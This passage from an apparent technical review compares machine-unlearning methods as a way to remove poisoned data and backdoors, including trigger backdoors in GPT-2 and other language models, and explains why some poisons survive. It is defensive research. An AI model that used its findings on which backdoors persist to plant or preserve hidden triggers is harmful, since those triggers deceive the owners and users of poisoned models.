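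The number of correct guesses gives a lower bound on $\varepsilon$, a measure of the gap between unlearned and retrained models. No outcome can be more than $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely under one as under the other, so perfect unlearning has an $\varepsilon$ of 0. Even after 50 epochs of unlearning, with pictures assigned at random, the bound was 81.5 for continued training on the retain set and 79.5 for gradient ascent followed by such training.

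These bounds are so large ($e^{80}$ is about $10^{35}$) because they cover 3,000 guesses at once. By the paper's formula, an auditor who gets about two-thirds of the guesses right reaches a bound of about 80. As in the Gaussian test, weak evidence about each picture adds up to very strong evidence about the group. A simpler sign is that the networks classified 59% of the forget set correctly but only 53% or 54% of the test pictures, whereas a retrained network should do about equally well on both.

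Sarmasarkar and colleagues found bounds near zero for methods with proven guarantees, and call the contrast a sharp separation. They audited the two kinds of method differently, however, so the comparison is less direct than it looks. For model clipping, one of the methods with a guarantee, the auditor guessed about six groups of 750 pictures in each of 100 runs. Even perfect guessing would have given a bound of only about 3.

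Results also varied between datasets. On a small network trained on Shakespeare's plays, gradient ascent followed by clean training had a bound of 0.17, while clean training alone had a bound of 16. A model's owner therefore can't assume that a method that passes a strict audit on one task will pass on another.

Other auditors use gradients without planting anything in the data. *WARP* (2025) compares an example's gradient before and after unlearning and measures how unusual the change is relative to the changes for unseen examples. This requires access to both sets of parameters, which a model's owner has but an outside auditor may not.

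### Does a harmless trace matter?

One could object that this isn't poisoning in the ordinary sense, because the noise doesn't make the model misbehave on any input. An owner who wants to remove a backdoor has little reason to care whether a statistical test can tell recorded noise from fresh noise 55% of the time.

A retrained model would carry no trace of the noise, because its training data doesn't include it. A shift more than six standard errors from zero therefore shows that the unlearned model isn't equivalent to a retrained one, however it behaves. That rules out exact removal, but it is weaker evidence against approximate unlearning, which by definition tolerates some gap. Pawelczyk and colleagues do not say how large a shift would be acceptable.

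The reply also doesn't show that a remaining trace predicts remaining misbehaviour, and the main study's results suggest that either can persist after most of the other is gone. Continued gradient descent repaired most of the damage from indiscriminate poisoning in ResNet-18 but left the Gaussian trace intact. In GPT-2, the "Disney" backdoor still worked after noisy gradient descent had removed most of the larger Gaussian trace. These comparisons are indirect because the researchers planted each poison in a separate model, but they give a model's owner no reason to treat a good Gaussian score as evidence that a backdoor is gone.

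The test also doesn't work on a real attacker's poison, because it requires the exact noise added to each example. A model's owner could plant noisy examples before training and later unlearn them together with any poison they find. That would show how thoroughly the method removed the owner's examples, but the attacker's might be harder to remove.

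## Which poisons does approximate unlearning remove?

Approximate unlearning can remove simple backdoors from image classifiers, and it can undo some of the harm from wrong labels. The evidence conflicts on gradient-matched poisons, which mostly survived unlearning in the main study by Pawelczyk and colleagues.

### Patch backdoors

The broadest test is MUBox, a benchmark built by Li and colleagues. They added a 4×4 patch to the corner of 5,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, a tenth of the set, and labelled them all as class 0. They then gave each method the complete list of poisoned pictures. Most methods, including SCRUB, SSD and SalUn, reduced the attack success rate to a low level and kept accuracy high. The retrained model's rate was still about 10%, because a tenth of the test pictures belong to class 0 and count as successes.

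Five methods failed. L-CODEC made the network assign almost every picture to class 0, so accuracy was 10% and the attack success rate was near 100%. FCS preserved accuracy but left the attack success rate at 35%. If the network still classified the real class-0 pictures correctly, the patch made it misclassify about 28% of pictures from other classes. MSG, CT and NIU also left high success rates. FCS, MSG, CT and NIU are the benchmark's only entries from the 2023 NeurIPS unlearning challenge.

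Long running times don't explain the successes. When Li and colleagues timed the methods on removing 1,000 ordinary images, most took less than 10% as long as retraining. SCRUB took 3% and SSD took less than 1%.

Some of the successes are surprising, however. The Amnesiac method, which subtracts stored training updates, left accuracy at 70% or lower in all five of the benchmark's tests on unpoisoned data. The Second-order method barely changed the network's behaviour in any of those tests. If such a small update removed the backdoor, the backdoor may have been unusually fragile.

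Goel and colleagues added a smaller patch to between 100 and 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, turning 0.3% of each picture's pixels white. They mainly studied what happens when only some of the poison is known, but they also tested the complete list. SCRUB removed the backdoor only when they had identified most of the poison, and only with particular settings. It did much better on a set of medical scans with two classes, where moving away from the false label leaves only the true one.

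SSD removed the patch backdoor even when Goel and colleagues gave it only 10% of the poisoned pictures. It also reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures, by 8.9 points from 90.5% on CIFAR-10 and by 3.3 points on CIFAR-100.

Part of this damage may come from the way Goel and colleagues chose SSD's settings. They favoured settings that made the network change its answer on as many of the known poisoned pictures as possible. *Potion* points out a flaw in this rule: some of the poisoned pictures already belonged to class 0, so their labels were correct, and SSD could change the network's answers on those pictures only by damaging it.

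The Potion method instead starts with a gentle version of SSD and shrinks more parameters at each step. It stops when accuracy on the known poison, measured against the attacker's labels, falls below 20% of its starting value. It also estimates each parameter's importance with a measure that produces fewer extreme values, because a bad estimate can make SSD shrink a parameter that matters for clean pictures.

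The table shows results when every poisoned picture is identified, averaged over CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and three amounts of poison. "Healed" compares the network's accuracy on pictures containing the trigger with a fully retrained network's.

| Method | Poison healed | Change in ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 18.2% | 0 |
| SSD | 85.9% | −4.1 points |
| Potion | 94.5% | −1.2 points |
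| Retrained | 100.0% | +0.2 points |

Potion therefore comes close to retraining, and on CIFAR-10 it took about 8% as long. Listing more of the poisoned examples hardly improves its results. It healed 93.7% on average across lists containing between 10% and 100% of the poison, so most of the remaining gap comes from the method itself.

Potion is less effective against some other triggers. With a larger network and pictures from ten ImageNet classes, it healed 97% of the poison when the trigger was a patch and 81% when the trigger was a faint wave pattern over the whole picture. On the full ImageNet dataset, with 1,000 classes, it healed 71% and 68%, respectively. These averages include cases where the list of poisoned examples was incomplete, so they may slightly understate how much Potion could heal with a complete list.

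### Wrong labels

Goel and colleagues also tested class confusion, which swaps labels between two similar classes. They again used cats and dogs in CIFAR-10, mislabelling half of each, and also swapped labels between maples and oaks in CIFAR-100 on a smaller scale.

SSD brought no improvement over the damaged network here at any level of identification, even after a search of 50 combinations of settings each time. Continued training on the retain set did better than SCRUB, although SCRUB had done better on the patch backdoor.

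In MUBox, the results also depended on the number of wrong labels. Li and colleagues paired the ten CIFAR-10 classes and swapped labels within each pair. They measured test accuracy and the share of mislabelled training pictures that the network still gave the false label.

With 2,500 wrong labels, the most effective methods were SCRUB, SalUn, FCS, NIU and Unrolling, a method that estimates and reverses the effect of the forget set on training. The ℓ1-sparsity method restored test accuracy, but the network still gave most of the poisoned pictures their false labels. With 5,000 wrong labels, ℓ1-sparsity gave the best balance of all the methods, and NIU was no longer among the successful ones. First-order and Second-order, which had also failed to remove the false labels when there were 2,500, succeeded with 5,000.

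Oddly, some methods worked better against more poison. Each method used the settings from its original paper, and some updates grow with the size of the forget set, so settings that were too weak for 2,500 pictures may have been strong enough for 5,000.

A method that removes one kind of poison may not remove another. FCS and NIU worked against 2,500 wrong labels but not against the patch. SSD removed the patch, but it lowered test accuracy when it removed wrong labels.

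### Discovery rate and statistical regularity

In *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) tried to organise these mixed results by classifying each unlearning task by two properties. The discovery rate is the share of the corrupted examples that the owner has found, so it is 100% when every one is known. Statistical regularity is how much the corrupted examples have in common.

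They suggest measuring regularity with a consistency score. For a corrupted example with input $x$ and label $y$, it is roughly

$$C(x, y) = \mathbb{E}_D\big[P\big(f_{D \setminus (x,y)}(x) = y\big)\big]$$

where $D$ is a random sample of the corrupted data and $f_{D \setminus (x,y)}$ is a model trained on that sample without the example itself. The score is high if the other corrupted examples are enough to teach the model this one's label. A shared patch gives a high score, because a model that has learned the patch from other pictures will give the attacker's label to this one. Random wrong labels give a low score, because each is unrelated to the rest. Swapped labels between two classes fall in between.

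Schoepf and colleagues found that whether each earlier method worked depended on how regular the corruption was and how much of it had been identified. Potion worked well on the patch but failed on less regular corruptions, even when every corrupted example was identified. Gradient ascent also did worse as the corruptions became less regular. SCRUB and other methods that train on the retain set did poorly when the owner had missed some of the corrupted examples, especially with the patch.

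Their own method, REM, is meant to work everywhere in the space. It has four steps:

1. Expand the network by adding new neurons with random starting values.
2. Remove the known corruption from the original neurons with NPO, using only the forget set. Stop when accuracy on the false labels falls below 20%.
3. Repair the network by training it on the whole dataset, including the corrupted examples. Each example passes through all the original neurons but only a fixed, random selection of the new ones. The known corrupted examples all share one selection, so those neurons learn the corruption. Meanwhile, NPO keeps the corruption out of the original neurons.
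4. Drop the new neurons.

The new neurons are also meant to store the effects of corrupted examples the owner has missed. In one test, the owner had found half of the patched pictures. The original network at first gave the attacker's label to 99% of the poisoned pictures. Over five epochs of unlearning, that share fell to about 10%, the level of chance, while the expanded network continued to give the attacker's label.

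The table shows average scores with 1,000 corrupted examples. "Healed" here is accuracy on the corrupted training pictures, measured against their true labels. The combined score multiplies this accuracy by accuracy on clean test pictures. The second network is a vision transformer trained on photographs of house numbers.

| Method | Healed, ResNet-9 | Clean accuracy, ResNet-9 | Combined, ResNet-9 | Combined, transformer |
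|---|---|---|---|---|
| REM | 81.2% | 90.5% | 73.4 | 73.3 |
| NPO | 64.8% | 87.6% | 56.4 | 65.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 64.0% | 87.0% | 55.5 | 67.1 |
| Retrained without known corruption | 53.6% | 90.5% | 48.5 | 56.4 |
| Continued training | 49.1% | 90.7% | 44.5 | 54.1 |
| SCRUB | 47.1% | 90.7% | 42.7 | 55.3 |
| Potion | 49.4% | 53.1% | 36.2 | ran out of memory |
| No unlearning | 35.3% | 89.9% | 31.7 | 51.0 |

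These scores are weak evidence of how well a method works when every corrupted example is known. Each score averages 30 combinations of ten discovery rates, from 10% to 100%, and three kinds of corruption, and only three of those combinations have a discovery rate of 100%. Retraining gives the ideal result in those three, but its average is below gradient ascent's because in the other 27 it trains on the corrupted examples that the owner missed. REM's 25-point lead over retraining must therefore come almost entirely from cases where the owner missed some corrupted examples.

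Redirection, which gives REM its name, also accounts for only a small part of REM's advantage over NPO. When Schoepf and colleagues replaced redirection with ordinary training on the retain set but kept NPO, the combined score was 69.8, which is 13 points above NPO alone and less than 4 below the full method. Redirection should matter even less when every poisoned example is identified, because the retain set then contains no corruption to redirect.

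REM took 10.7% as long as the original training, about the main study's limit. But Schoepf and colleagues did not test it on gradient-matched poisons, and nobody else appears to have done so.

REM would probably need changes before it could handle poisons with correct labels, because, like gradient ascent, it lowers the network's accuracy on the labels in the forget set. Potion's stopping rule has the same problem. The "healed" score doesn't suit these poisons either, because a network can classify all of them correctly and still misclassify the attacker's target.

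### A conflicting result on gradient matching

Li, Li and colleagues (2024) tested other methods on gradient matching in *Δ-Influence*. They poisoned 500 CIFAR-10 pictures and reported that the attack was easier to remove than Pawelczyk and colleagues' results had suggested.

They started with one misclassified test picture, not a list of the poisoned examples, and estimated how much each training picture influenced that prediction. Then they changed the test picture and its label in various ways, for example by blurring the picture, and flagged the training pictures whose influence repeatedly fell by a large amount. The flagged pictures became the forget set.

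This set contained only 19% of the poisons, yet retraining without it removed the error in every run. Continued training on the remaining data worked about as well. It also removed a patch backdoor and a backdoor that spread a faint pattern over the whole picture. SCRUB and SSD removed the poisons too, but accuracy fell because the forget set included many clean pictures.

The researchers also retrained without the other 81% of the poisons, leaving the flagged ones in, and the error remained in every run. They concluded that a small number of poisons cause nearly all of the effect.

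The clean pictures in the flagged set make that conclusion less certain. The set was 3.3% poisoned, with roughly 100 poisons and 2,800 clean pictures. The method flagged those clean pictures because they also seemed to support the wrong prediction, so removing them may have helped correct it. The comparison set of unflagged poisons contained no clean pictures. Removing only the flagged poisons would have separated their effect from that of the clean pictures.

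The result is also based on few cases. Each gradient-matching attack has a single target image, and the researchers averaged three runs for each dataset. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested unlearning on about 29 targets.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in nearly every part of their design. The table summarises the image experiments, with the share of poisoned data for CIFAR-10.

| Study | Attacks | Poisoned share | Unlearning compute, relative to training | Settings | Measure of success |
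|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | Gradient matching, gradient cancelling | 1.5–2.5% | Usually up to 10% | Mostly small steps | Attack success on targets; test accuracy |
| Li and colleagues (MUBox) | Patch, paired label swaps | 5–10% | Under 10% for most methods | From each original paper | Attack success; false labels still given |
| Goel and colleagues | Patch, class confusion | 0.2–10% | SSD 4%, continued training 21%, SCRUB 34% | Best of up to 50 combinations | True-label accuracy on affected test pictures |
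| *Potion* | Patch | 0.2–2% | 8% | Automatic search | True-label accuracy on triggered test pictures |
| Schoepf and colleagues | Patch, class confusion, random labels | 2% | REM 11%, SCRUB 14% | One set for all REM tests | True-label accuracy on corrupted training pictures, times test accuracy |
| Li and colleagues (Δ-Influence) | Gradient matching, patch, faint pattern | About 1% | About 25% of training steps for continued training | Based on Goel and colleagues | Attack success below 5% |

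One defence of the main study is that its attacks on images are more adversarial than patch attacks. A patch attacker adds the same few pixels to every poisoned picture and changes its label, so an unlearning method has an obvious pattern to find and a wrong answer to suppress. Gradient matching adds no obvious pattern and leaves the labels unchanged.

This difference probably explains much of the disagreement, but an attack's sophistication alone doesn't reliably predict whether its effects survive. Continued training repaired most of the damage from gradient cancelling, which is also a carefully optimised attack, while the "Disney" backdoor in GPT-2 survived even though it needed only a common word and false labels.

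The number of poisoned pictures matters less than one might expect. MUBox used nearly seven times as many as the main study's basic set-up, which gives methods such as gradient ascent more examples to use. But SSD also removed patch backdoors when Goel and colleagues poisoned only 100 pictures.

The choice of settings could matter a great deal, especially for SSD. Goel and colleagues searched thresholds from 0.1 to 1,000,000, a much wider range than the one in the main study's plot. By their timings, 50 separate runs of SSD would take 90 minutes, compared with 50 minutes for retraining, although an owner could shorten this by calculating each parameter's importance once and reusing it.

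Different training settings may also explain why the studies disagree about continued training. Goel and colleagues continued training for about ten epochs, much like the main study, but their original training lasted about 40 epochs instead of 100. They also reused the original training settings, with a starting step size of 0.025, which is 25 times the main study's 0.001. The Δ-Influence experiments followed their protocol. The larger steps may have helped remove the poison, as may the shorter original training, by leaving the poison less firmly learned.

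No study has compared patch backdoors and gradient-matched poisons using complete lists of the poisoned examples, the same methods and the same budget. The most useful next experiment would run continued training with the complete list of gradient-matched poisons, try the larger step size within the 10% limit, and count how many of a few dozen targets the network still misclassifies.

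## Why do the other poisons survive?

Two problems seem to cause most of the failures. Clean data produces almost no gradient against a behaviour that never appears on clean inputs, so continued training on it leaves that behaviour intact. Methods that train against the poisoned examples produce a strong gradient, but their objectives have no built-in stopping point. Much of the evidence comes from linear models and from forget sets without poison, so it only partly explains the results on deep networks.

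### A larger shift

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poisoned examples move a model's parameters much further than ordinary examples do. Undoing a larger shift usually takes more steps, so a method with a tenth of the original compute would run out of compute before it finished.

They tested this with logistic regression, whose convex loss makes it easier to trace a difference between two models back to their data. They took a ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 pictures, removed its last layer, and used the 4,096 numbers it produced for each picture as inputs to a ten-class regression. Then they trained the regression with and without 384 poisoned pictures and measured

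$$\|\theta(D) - \theta(D \setminus F)\|_1$$

where $D$ is the full training set and $F$ is the forget set. This is the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' parameters. Both targeted and indiscriminate poisons produced a much larger shift than 384 random clean pictures did.

However, a larger shift doesn't necessarily need a much larger budget. Near the lowest point of a convex loss, gradient descent shrinks the remaining error by a roughly constant factor at each step. If that factor is 0.9, a shift ten times as large needs only 22 extra steps, and ten epochs on CIFAR-10 contain thousands. The measure also depends on how the change is distributed across the regression's roughly 41,000 weights. For the same straight-line distance, the sum is about 200 times larger when the change is spread evenly over all the weights than when it affects only one.

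The size of the shift doesn't predict which poisons survive, either. Indiscriminate poisons moved the regression much further than random pictures did, yet continued gradient descent repaired most of their damage in ResNet-18.

An experiment on ordinary data also suggests that the compute budget isn't the main obstacle. In *Attribute-to-Delete*, Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the original network to reproduce the outputs of a network retrained without the forget set, using the forget set and a sample of the retain set. An owner never has those outputs. The fine-tuned network closely matched the retrained network's behaviour with less than 5% of the compute of retraining. Training a new network until it did equally well on the forget set took more than 60%.

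So fine-tuning could easily produce a network that behaved like the retrained one, at least for forget sets without poison. Repeating the experiment with gradient-matched poisons would test the first hypothesis directly. If fine-tuning on the retrained network's outputs removed the error within the usual budget, the size of the shift could not be why other methods fail.

### A shift that clean data barely touches

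Pawelczyk and colleagues' second hypothesis is that poison moves the parameters at right angles to the changes that clean examples produce. If so, gradient descent on clean data could not undo the shift, however many steps it took.

To test this, they generated 10,000 examples with 1,000 input values each. The first 50 values had a variance of 1 and the other 950 had a variance of 0.0001. They labelled half of the examples with one linear rule and the rest with another, and both rules used only the first 50 values. They then made 1,000 indiscriminate poisons by gradient cancelling and trained a linear regression on the corrupted data.

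At each step of further training on clean data, they measured the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the direction from the poisoned model to the retrained one. A cosine of 0 means that the two are at right angles. They report that the cosine stayed small for the poisons. For comparison, they removed 3,200 clean examples, choosing that number so that both removals shifted the parameters by the same amount. This separates the effect of direction from the effect of size.

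A worked example shows why direction matters so much. In a linear regression with uncorrelated inputs, let $e$ be the error in one parameter and $v$ the variance of its input. If the loss is half the squared error, each step of gradient descent changes $e$ to

$$e_{t+1} = (1 - \eta v)\, e_t$$

With a step size $\eta$ of 0.1 and a variance of 1, each step multiplies the error by 0.9, so removing 99% of the error takes 44 steps. With a variance of 0.0001, each step multiplies it by 0.99999. About 90% of the error remains after 10,000 steps, and removing 99% takes about 460,000.

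Larger steps can't close this gap. With a step size above 2, the error along the high-variance inputs grows. Even at that limit, the low-variance input would need about 23,000 steps.

Poison can move the parameters along these weak directions quickly because the attacker chooses its input values. The gradient-cancelling attack could change an example by any amount, so the poisons could have large values where clean examples have values near zero. Once the owner removes the poisons, only the clean examples can move the parameters back.

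The small cosine is weaker evidence than it looks. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.03, and random variation between small batches can hide a useful trend in the gradient. Thousands of steps with a small cosine can also add up to progress if the cosine keeps the same sign.

The models probably hadn't converged either. By a rough calculation, removing 3,200 clean examples would change the exact solution by several hundred on the researchers' measure, nearly all of it along the weak input directions, but the change they matched was only about 3.3. Training must have stopped well short of the exact solution, or something else must have limited how far the parameters moved. If training stopped early, a retrained model is clean along the weak directions because training never moved its parameters along them, not because clean data pulls every model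 to the same values.

### Which damage clean data can repair

The hypothesis seems to conflict with the main results, because Pawelczyk and colleagues tested it on indiscriminate poisons, and those are the poisons that continued gradient descent repairs best in the deep network. The worked example suggests how the hypothesis and the results could both hold.

Suppose poison has left an error of 1 in the parameter for a weak input. A clean example typically has a value of about 0.01 for that input, so the error changes its prediction by only about 0.01. Errors along weak directions therefore do little harm on clean data. Damage that noticeably lowers accuracy on clean test data must lie mostly along directions that clean examples affect, so training on clean examples can repair it.

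With a backdoor, however, the same error of 1 changes the prediction by 3 if an example containing the trigger has a value of 3 on the weak input. Training on clean data barely changes the error, and clean test accuracy doesn't reveal it. The second hypothesis therefore fits backdoors, targeted errors and Gaussian traces better than it fits the indiscriminate poisons in the experiment.

The example also fits what Bouger and colleagues saw in language models. Training on ordinary web text left backdoors intact, but adding the trigger to 1% of the samples, with normal continuations, removed them within 20 steps. In the worked example, giving 1% of the clean data a value of 3 on the weak input would raise that input's variance from 0.0001 to about 0.09. Removing 99% of the error would then take about 510 steps instead of 460,000.

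Deep networks add a further complication, because they often have enough parameters to fit every training example. Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025), in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*, studied methods that make an update of the form

$$\theta^* - P_R \nabla L_R(\theta^*) + P_F \nabla L_F(\theta^*) + \xi$$

where $\theta^*$ is the trained model's parameters, $P_R$ and $P_F$ are matrices that scale the two gradients, and $\xi$ is random noise with mean zero. This covers descent on the retain set, ascent on the forget set and combinations of the two. If the model fits every example exactly, both gradients are zero, and the update only adds noise.

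The theorem describes the extreme case in which gradients are exactly zero. The usual classification loss approaches zero without reaching it, so real gradients are small but nonzero, and gradient ascent's updates can start small and grow. But the poisoned network can still be one of many that fit the clean data perfectly, so low loss on the retain set is not enough to identify the retrained network.

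Block and colleagues therefore define the goal as the simplest network that fits the retain set, for example the one with the smallest parameters. Their method makes the parameters smaller through changes that, to a first approximation, leave the network's outputs on clean examples the same. In the worked example, this would directly shrink the error on the weak input. They report strong results on three tasks, including data poisoning.

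Ordinary training already includes a mild version of this, called weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. If clean data doesn't affect a parameter, weight decay would shrink it by only about 2% over ten epochs, at the settings Pawelczyk and colleagues list for gradient descent and assuming batches of 128 pictures.

*How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?* reports that extra parameters helped unlearning on tests based on a network's performance. Such tests may not reveal whether the parameters still carry a trace of the forgotten data.

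### Why the poisoned examples don't solve the problem

Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude from their second hypothesis that removing the poison completely requires updates that use the poisoned examples. Yet four of the methods they tested do use them, and neither hypothesis explains why those methods fail. After indiscriminate poisoning, gradient ascent and NegGrad+ reduced ResNet-18 to 10% accuracy, no better than guessing among ten classes. Continued gradient descent did far better without using the poisoned examples.

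Ascent is supposed to approximately revert the earlier training, as Zhang and colleagues put it, but the gradients of the finished model differ from the gradients that shaped it. If training ran until the total gradient was zero, and we ignore weight decay, then

$$|R|\, g_R + |F|\, g_F = 0$$

where $g_R$ and $g_F$ are the average gradients on the retain set and the forget set, and $|R|$ and $|F|$ are the sizes of the sets. The first ascent step on the forget set therefore points in exactly the same direction as a descent step on the retain set. With 750 poisons among 50,000 pictures, it is about 66 times as long. At the start, the poisoned examples add speed but no new information about direction.

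The worked example shows what happens next. Suppose that every poison has a value of 1 on the weak input, that there are 66 clean examples for each poison, and that training has left the parameter at 1 when the clean value is 0. The value that fits the poisons best is then 1.0066. Ascent with a step size of 0.1 multiplies the distance from that value by 1.1 at each step, so after $t$ steps the parameter is

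$$\theta_t = 1.0066 - 0.0066 \times 1.1^t$$

It passes through the correct value of 0 at about step 53. By step 60 it is at −1, as wrong as before but in the opposite direction, and by step 100 it is at about −90. Ascent is much faster than clean training (53 steps rather than 460,000), but its objective gives no signal to stop at step 53.

The owner doesn't know what loss each forgotten example would have in the retrained model, which Georgiev and colleagues call the missing targets problem. When the researchers supplied the retrained model's outputs as targets, examples generally stayed unlearned as training continued.

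They also replaced these outputs with predictions. To compute the predictions, they trained many networks on random subsets of the data and estimated how much each example contributes to each output. The predictions worked nearly as well as the real outputs on their forget sets. Backdoors may be harder to predict this way because the method adds up the contributions of individual examples. Goel and colleagues found that a patch backdoor can survive retraining when only part of the poison is removed. If nearly every random subset contains enough poison to plant the backdoor, removing any one poisoned picture appears to have no effect, and the sum would wrongly predict that removing all of them has no effect either.

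### Ascent on correctly labelled examples

Ascent is least suitable when the poisoned examples have correct labels, because a retrained model would usually classify them correctly too. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, make this precise for forget sets chosen at random. If $A_T$ and $A_F$ are the retrained model's accuracies on the test distribution and the forget set, then

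$$P\big(|A_T - A_F| \ge \epsilon\big) \le 2\exp\big(-2|F|\epsilon^2\big)$$

For a forget set of 750 pictures, the chance of a gap of five percentage points or more is less than 5%. Therefore, if a method makes the model do much worse on the forget set than on test pictures, it is almost certainly moving the model away from the retrained one.

This applies most directly to Gaussian poisons. In the main study, these were chosen at random and kept their correct labels, although the added noise may make them harder to classify. Gradient-matched poisons aren't a random sample, but a retrained network should still classify most of them correctly.

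Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also found cases in which combining descent on the retain set with ascent on the forget set moves a model the wrong way from the first step. They used a simplified logistic regression with a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights. In one version, the final weight $w$ of a feature satisfies

$$w e^{w} = \frac{s}{\lambda}$$

where $s$ depends on how common the feature is in the data. Suppose there are 900 retained and 100 forgotten examples, and a useful feature appears in 100 of the retained and 5 of the forgotten ones. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the results are:

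| Training | $s$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Original, on all the data | 105/1,000 = 0.105 | 1.78 |
| Retrained on the retain set | 100/900 = 0.111 | 1.81 |
| Descent and ascent combined | 100/900 − 5/100 = 0.061 | 1.44 |

Retraining slightly strengthens the feature because it is more common in the remaining data, whereas descent and ascent together weaken it by about ten times as much. Early stopping can't help, because taking no steps would have been better than taking any. Ascent on clean-label poisons carries a similar risk, because it also weakens features that the network needs for other pictures of the same class.

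This argument is strongest against methods that weight ascent heavily. The calculation above weights the average losses on the two sets equally, but the main study's version of NegGrad+ gave the forget set a weight of only 0.001. With that weighting, the feature's final weight would be 1.81, the same as after retraining, so the example doesn't explain why NegGrad+ failed.

Later training on clean data doesn't always repair the damage from ascent. In a second example, Mavrothalassitis and colleagues built a tiny classifier that had to forget two points with the same positions and labels as two retained points. Ascent on the first pair cancelled descent on the second, so the classifier trained as if all four were absent. The best solution without those four points classifies 10 of the 12 retained points correctly, compared with 11 after retraining. It is also a local minimum, a low point that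 is not the lowest, so further gradient descent on the retain set doesn't move the classifier.

ResNet-9 networks trained on CIFAR-10 showed related failures. Most runs of gradient ascent, with or without clean data, either barely changed the network or severely damaged it. When the forget set contained highly influential training pictures, no run showed any sign of unlearning. When it contained ten random pictures, some runs of ascent appeared to succeed, but an owner would have needed to know the right step size and stopping time in advance. None of these forget sets contained poison, but attackers design poison to have a large influence, so the failure on influential pictures may be the more relevant result.

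Ascent can work under other conditions. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2025), in *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that a single ascent step of the right size brings some simple models close to a retrained one. The idea is easiest to see in a linear classifier with two classes, labelled $y = \pm 1$. Long training brings its parameters close, apart from their overall scale, to

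$$w = \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i\, x_i$$

where $\lambda_i \ge 0$ is the contribution of example $i$. An ascent step on one example subtracts a multiple of $y_i x_i$, so a step of the right size removes exactly that example's term.

Retraining would also change the other examples' contributions. These changes are small if the inputs are nearly at right angles to each other, as Melamed and colleagues assume. Poisoned inputs that share a trigger have a common component, so they may not satisfy this assumption. The owner also has to choose the step size correctly, and the main study's version of ascent takes many steps rather than one.

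Together, the two papers suggest that ascent works best when the forgotten examples share few features with the retained ones. Blocking changes that would affect clean data might improve it. *Go Beyond Your Means* (2025) introduces OrthoGrad, which estimates the gradients of a small retain set and keeps the unlearning updates at right angles to them. The method is meant for owners with little retained data, and the paper notes that mixtures of ascent and descent are hard to stabilise. If the second hypothesis of Pawelczyk and colleagues is right, such updates should work well on poison, because the necessary correction lies in those directions. But protecting clean data doesn't determine when the ascent should stop.

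### Where the network stores the poison

How easily a method can remove a poison may also depend on how many parameters the poison involves. Goel and colleagues used this idea to explain why SSD removed their patch backdoor but not the confusion caused by swapped labels. SSD should work best when a few parameters stand out.

SSD computes an importance ratio for every parameter, which compares the forget set with the retain set. For the patch backdoor, a few parameters had ratios of around 800, while the highest ratio for the swapped labels was below 200. This makes sense because a patch is a single feature that the network links to a single class, and a few weights could form that link. Confusing two kinds of animal probably involves many of the features the network uses to recognise both.

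The highest ratio can't be the whole explanation, though. The original SSD paper used a threshold of 10 for a similar network, and a ratio of nearly 200 is far above that, so SSD could have selected parameters in both cases. The outcome probably depends more on whether shrinking the selected parameters removes the whole error without harming ordinary recognition. A parameter can also have a high ratio because it has almost no importance for clean data, even if it contributes little to the backdoor.

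If this account is right, gradient-matched poisons, which lack a shared trigger, should produce fewer extreme ratios than a patch does. Measuring the ratios for both attacks in the same network would test that. If the prediction held, it would help explain why SSD removes patches but failed in the main study, though that study's settings could also be the reason.

In language models, the evidence on where backdoors are stored is mixed. Bouger and colleagues cite research in which switching off about 3% of a model's attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, suppressed a backdoor. They also cite a study in which triggers that switch a model's output to another language worked largely through attention heads the model already used to represent the output language. Removing those heads could impair the model's normal use of language.

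### How far a model has to move

Bouger and colleagues also measured how much a model's internal activity has to change before a backdoor stops working. They first removed a backdoor and recorded how much each component's activity changed on text containing the backdoor's trigger. Then they trained the same starting model to ignore a different trigger and recorded the changes again. The smaller the sum of the absolute differences between the two records, the closer the second training run came to the changes that removed the first backdoor.

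The smaller this distance was, the less often the first backdoor worked. The average rank correlation between the two was 0.88 to 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models and 0.72 in the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model. These figures may overstate the relationship because many of the data points are successive steps of the same training runs.

The attack success rate stayed high until the distance fell to a critical level, then dropped sharply. If unlearning with poisoned examples behaves the same way, an owner who stops at a tenth of the training compute might see no improvement even though the model has already made most of the necessary change. This would support a modified form of the first hypothesis, in which the outcome depends on how far the model has moved in the right direction rather than how far the poison moved it overall.

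### Could a removed backdoor return?

If the threshold is sharp, a model that has only just crossed it might start responding to the trigger again after a small change, such as further training for a new task. A method that moved the model well past the threshold would leave a wider margin. Bouger and colleagues measured whether the response to the trigger was removed but did not test whether it later returned, so this remains a prediction.

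If an owner uses one of the adapter-based methods that Zhao and colleagues compared, anyone who detaches the adapter gets the original poisoned model, with its backdoor intact. Training the adapter further could also weaken whatever part of it counteracts the trigger. An attack success rate measured immediately after unlearning doesn't distinguish a backdoor that the adapter suppresses from one that is gone.

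## What would guarantee removal, and at what cost?

A low attack success rate doesn't prove that a backdoor is gone, so an owner may want a procedure that guarantees removal by design. REM doesn't guarantee it, and neither does noisy gradient descent as the main study ran it. Retraining does. Returning to an early checkpoint, training on separate shards, and certified unlearning also do under certain conditions. Each guarantee covers only the examples on the owner's list, so these methods help little if the list misses some of the poison.

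### Retraining from scratch

Retraining on the retain set removes the poison's influence completely but, as Pawelczyk and colleagues note, is often impractical for large models. The amount of computation barely depends on how much poison there is. Removing 750 pictures from 50,000 leaves 98.5% of the data, so retraining takes 98.5% of the original computation. Retraining after removing a single picture would take slightly more.

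Retraining needs no special preparation, but the owner must still have the training data. Training is partly random, so the new model will also differ from the old one in ways unrelated to the poison, and the owner has to repeat any tests the old model passed.

### Returning to a checkpoint

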